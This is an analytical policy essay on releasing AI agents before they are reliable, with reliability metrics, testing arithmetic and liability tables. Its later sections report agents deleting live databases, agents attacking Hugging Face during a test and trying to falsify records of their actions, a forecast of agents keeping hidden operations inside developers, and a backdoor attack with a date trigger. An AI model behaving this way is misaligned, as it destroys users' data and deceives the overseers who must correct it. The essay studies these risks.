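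Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objects to where the company puts the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he argues that its post on safety subtly favors releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI does write that if risks became unacceptable, it might limit a model to trusted users, or release tools that an AI had built instead of the AI itself. But it gives no figure for an unacceptable risk. Since nobody has published failure rates for agents in ordinary use, most release decisions will depend on who bears the burden of proof, and Brundage is right to care about it. It seems fairer to put the burden on developers, because they have the logs.

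### The comparison with self-driving cars

People who favor early release also point out that humans make mistakes. An agent that sometimes deletes the wrong file may still be better than a tired employee, and if it is, waiting for a perfect agent does harm.

The best-developed version of this argument is about self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND modeled American road deaths under different dates for introducing the cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of their 500 scenarios.

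| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting did not save more lives over the long term in any of the 500 scenarios. Most of the 1.1 million lives are saved in later years, because cars already on the road keep improving and have had 20 more years to replace older ones. The small safety advantage at the start accounts for little of the total. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so cars that were 10% safer would have saved at most 3,700 of them, even if they had replaced every other car.

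The comparison with agents fails mainly because nobody knows how often people cause the same accidents. Kalra and Groves could assume a car that was 10% safer than a person because governments count road deaths and estimate how far people drive. There is no similar record of how many tasks programmers complete for each live database they delete. People do make such mistakes (a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume), but without a rate we can't tell whether the PocketOS agent was slightly safer than a programmer or ten times more dangerous. Taobao's experiment, one of the few to measure people and an agent on the same job, measured speed and satisfaction, not serious accidents.

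A company could make a rough baseline by counting the outages and deletions its staff caused last year, dividing by the number of changes they made, and comparing that rate with the rate for an agent doing similar work. Until somebody does this, the fact that people also make mistakes is a reason to measure both, but it doesn't show that an agent has met the human standard.

Agents also spread faster than new cars, within months. Because drivers keep their cars for years, a late start in RAND's model delays the benefits by decades. With agents, a nine-week delay like the one for Mythos Preview deprives users of roughly nine weeks of benefits, with little further loss after that.

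Kalra did not recommend releasing self-driving cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between", because a bad crash could set off a backlash that stopped the industry and led to the most deaths. She also said that there was no accepted method for showing that a car had reached a given level of safety. RAND discloses that her husband had co-founded a company that develops self-driving vehicles, and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the study.

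*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than humans and treats resistance to them as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake. That fits RAND's expectation of how the technology would develop, but it doesn't show whether an earlier release would have made the cars this safe sooner.

### Bystanders who never agreed

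The owner of an inbox can weigh the time an agent saves her against the risk to her mail, but the stranger who lost a place on the gym waitlist and the drivers whose car reservations disappeared had no such choice. Benefiting from an agent doesn't obviously entitle the person who runs it to risk other people's data, and there is usually no practical way to ask everyone who might be affected.

But people often put strangers at risk without asking. Drivers, for example, don't get the consent of every pedestrian they pass. If every small risk required consent, most everyday activities would be impossible. Most societies accept the risk from driving because drivers must have a license, obey speed limits and carry insurance, and because most pedestrians benefit from roads too.

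Agents don't yet meet comparable conditions. An owner needs no license or insurance to let one send messages or use a company's live systems, and the person on the gym waitlist did not benefit from Andrew's agent. The lack of consent is therefore a good reason to require such conditions for agents that can affect outsiders, but a much weaker reason to hold back an agent that sorts its owner's documents without network access. The two are hard to tell apart in advance, since PocketOS's agent was supposed to work only in a test environment.

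Delaying an agent's release also doesn't protect bystanders while its developer trains and tests it. Toner calls this an enormous blind spot in policy in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). She writes that by July the White House was in effect requiring safety tests before a wide release, but companies were already using their newest systems internally. She compares AI developers to chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, where regulators oversee what happens inside as well as what leaves the site.

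She first proposes running companies' pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best model inside each company. For the longer run, she suggests adopting incident reporting rules and placing examiners inside the companies, as regulators do at major banks. Services Australia might have received its warning sooner under such reporting rules. More frequent testing could itself cause harm without better isolation, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time.

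### Carelessness after uneventful use

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, thinks that long stretches in which nothing goes wrong are themselves a danger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), an essay on his blog Embrace The Red, takes its title phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it for the way an organization gets used to breaking its own rules. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, data showed that cold weather worsened the erosion of a part, but people took the success of earlier flights as a sign of safety.

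Rehberger sees the same habit in companies that let a model's output trigger important actions without a check. A team takes a temporary shortcut, it works, and the shortcut becomes normal practice without anyone deciding to be reckless, particularly when competitors are moving fast. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post about Rehberger's essay, Willison (2025) worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused a loss big enough to make headlines.

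Some users show signs of this drift. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all of its permission requests, and Summer Yue gave OpenClaw her real inbox after weeks without trouble on a toy one. Relaxing after a good experience is sometimes reasonable, because a clean record is evidence, and somebody who ignored it would waste hours checking harmless work.

The mistake is to treat a clean record as stronger evidence than it is. An agent that does harm in 3% of its tasks has about one chance in 20 of completing 100 of them without doing any. So 100 tasks without harm make a harm rate well above 3% unlikely, which is enough assurance for sorting newsletters but far from enough for running a company's database. The record also applies only to similar work, and Yue's real inbox turned out to be different from the earlier tasks.

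Rehberger's point supports limiting what agents can do more than it supports releasing them later. People will grow careless with an agent whenever it comes out, and a more reliable agent fails less often, so they have fewer reminders to stay alert. A spending cap or a mailbox without a delete command keeps working after the owner has stopped paying attention.

### One fault copied to many users

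A programmer's mistake with a database usually damages one company, but an AI model that makes the same mistake may be in use at thousands. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing a database to an employee's mistake. About ten of them lose one in a typical year. If they all use the same agent instead, and each year there is a 1% chance that an update makes it delete databases everywhere, the long-run average is still ten losses a year. However, all 1,000 companies now lose their data in the same year, about once a century, and none lose any in the other years.

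Losses concentrated in one bad year would do more harm than the same losses spread over a century. PocketOS waited two days for Railway to find its data, even though it was apparently the only customer asking. If a thousand companies asked at once, the wait would be much longer.

Agents from different companies can have the same faults. In a reconstruction of the iCloud incident, coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic destroyed the files in every run. Embrace The Red describes an attack in which someone trains a hidden trigger into a model so that it starts compromising users' computers on certain days. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, and a few models are used for much of the world's work, so the damage could spread across many suppliers.

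Corrections spread quickly too. Once Railway's 48-hour delay was in place, it protected all its customers' volumes, whereas a thousand programmers would each have to learn the same lesson. A developer can also release an update to 1% of users first and watch for problems. That would catch a fault that appears within hours, but not one that is triggered on a later date.

### What "until reliable" means

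The proposal to "wait until agents are reliable" leaves out how reliable they must be, at which tasks and under which conditions. If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks has about a 37% chance of completing 100 in a row (0.99^100). It would need to succeed on 99.99% of tasks to have a 99% chance of completing all 100.

Real failures often aren't independent, and how they cluster matters a great deal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries the same task. Robustness is whether it can handle small changes, such as a reworded request or a failed tool. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Safety is how often it breaks a rule and how bad the consequences are.

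They measure the consistency of results by running each task several times and averaging the following score:

consistency on one task = (2 × share of attempts that succeed − 1)²

Two agents can each succeed 60% of the time and still differ greatly in consistency. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1 for consistency on every task, while one that succeeds on three of every five attempts at each task scores 0.04. The first agent's owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to somebody else, but the second agent's owner can't predict whether a given attempt will succeed.

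Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with five attempts at each. Over 24 months, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Agents handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when somebody reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

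Safety improved more than consistency. The latest leading models broke far fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The two sets of tasks are narrow, a language model judged the violations, and the study left out deliberate attacks. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra, which caused far fewer unintended outcomes than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests. So "small improvements" describes the two years up to mid-2026 and may not apply to the months since.

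Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their separate safety score can also hide such an agent. The score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4%. Anyone choosing between them should look at the chance of a violation and the average severity separately.

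How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. An agent that drafts replies for a person to send doesn't need to meet the standard of American aviation regulators, who aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

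### How much testing would prove it

Even after people agree on a number, somebody has to show that an agent meets it. Suppose the agent does harm in a fraction *r* of tasks. The chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without harm is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean tasks to bring that chance down to 5%, which works out at about:

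clean tasks needed ≈ 3 ÷ harm rate

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 tasks without a single harm, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one harm occurs during those 30,000 tasks, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a harm, or more than 340,000 years for one agent running continuously. To demonstrate such rates, aircraft makers supplement test flights with calculations based on how often each part fails and how many parts would have to fail together.

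Thirty thousand tasks is not many for a large developer. OpenAI tested Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Making the tasks representative is harder. If every project in the test had a separate test database, an agent could pass all 30,000 tasks and still wipe live data in half of the projects that don't have one. Passing any number of ordinary tasks also doesn't show that an agent would resist an attack, because an attacker looks for the rare request on which it fails.

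Models also change quickly. A developer that replaces its model every few months has to repeat the test or argue that the old result still applies. Customers may be using a different model by the time their records are long enough to be informative. For some kinds of work, a rule that held back every agent until its developer had proved a very low rate of harm could delay release indefinitely.

### An invented break-even calculation

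What rate a user needs to prove depends on what a failure costs. All the figures in this example are invented. An agent saves $20 each time it does a certain task, and a serious failure costs $200,000. On average, using it pays if:

failure rate × cost of a failure < saving per task

So the agent is worth using if it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. If good backups cut the cost of a failure to $2,000, that threshold rises to one failure in 100, which helps the case for using the agent as much as making the model 100 times more reliable would. Showing that the failure rate is low enough would also take only 300 tasks without a failure, instead of 30,000.

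Human error also raises the threshold for how often an agent can fail. If an employee doing the same task would cause the $200,000 loss once in 20,000 attempts, the agent's failure rate can exceed the employee's by one in 10,000, so the agent could fail three times in 20,000 tasks before the company was better off without it. A company that doesn't know its employees' failure rate lacks the baseline it needs to make this adjustment.

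An average can be a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt a firm. A firm with $150,000 in the bank could not survive a $200,000 loss, however many tasks it had saved money on before. It would need insurance or a much lower failure rate than the calculation suggests.

### When somebody else bears the loss

Now suppose the backups protect only the user. A failure still does $200,000 of damage, with $2,000 falling on the user and $198,000 on bystanders. This could happen if the agent publishes other people's private records. The table shows the average result per task.

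| Failure rate | User | Bystanders | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | gains $18 | lose $198 | lose $180 |
| 1 in 10,000 | gains $19.80 | lose $19.80 | break even |
| 1 in 100,000 | gains $19.98 | lose $1.98 | gain $18 |

A user who counts only their own gains and losses would run the agent at all three failure rates, and would stop only if it failed more than once in 100 tasks. Society as a whole benefits only if the agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. Between those two rates, users left to decide for themselves would run an agent that does more harm than good overall, even if they were all careful and well informed.

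At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the total gains from release exceed the losses, but they go to different people. Over 100,000 tasks, users gain about $2 million and one group of strangers loses $198,000. Users could cover that loss by paying $1.98 per task into an insurance fund, and would still gain about $18 per task. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, they would have to pay $198 per task to save $20, so they would stop using the agent. A rule that makes the agent's users or providers pay for the damage would therefore end the uses that aren't worthwhile and leave the rest alone, even if regulators didn't know the failure rate.

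In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. Liability would deal with much of the problem in the table, but only if victims can find out whose agent harmed them, which the owners of the German wiki could not easily do, and if the company can afford to pay. Compensation also can't restore a patient's privacy or replace asking people for their consent first. Harms like those have to be prevented by limiting what the agent can reach.

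### Preparing for failures instead of waiting them out

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover from them, the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping models scarce or on making every model well behaved. They accept that slowing down can buy valuable time, but they object to treating the status quo as the goal.

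The backups in the invented example are resilience on a small scale, and the real cases support the idea. PocketOS lost a weekend rather than its business because Railway had another copy of its data. But backups can't undo the leak of a document, and they often can't recover a cryptocurrency payment. Resilience also leaves some of the work to potential victims, and some of them, like the German wiki, are not equipped for it as Hugging Face was.

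Relying on recovery makes most sense if failures stay small and visible long enough for people to learn from them. Kapoor and Narayanan think this year's incidents fit that pattern, because people discovered the agents' behavior while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that they gave too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The second point weakens any plan that depends on companies preparing voluntarily.

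Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the attack, thinks it was more than halfway to agents taking over an AI company, and eventually much more. She expects that within about six months leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside their developer's systems. Her forecast is about the most advanced agents, many of them unreleased, and has little bearing on whether a shop should let an agent answer its customers.

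The agents repeatedly tried to replace records of their actions with false ones but mostly failed, and both sides can cite this as evidence. If later agents succeed, victims won't be able to start recovering from damage they don't know about, and the case for waiting will be much stronger than it is for agents that cause visible damage.
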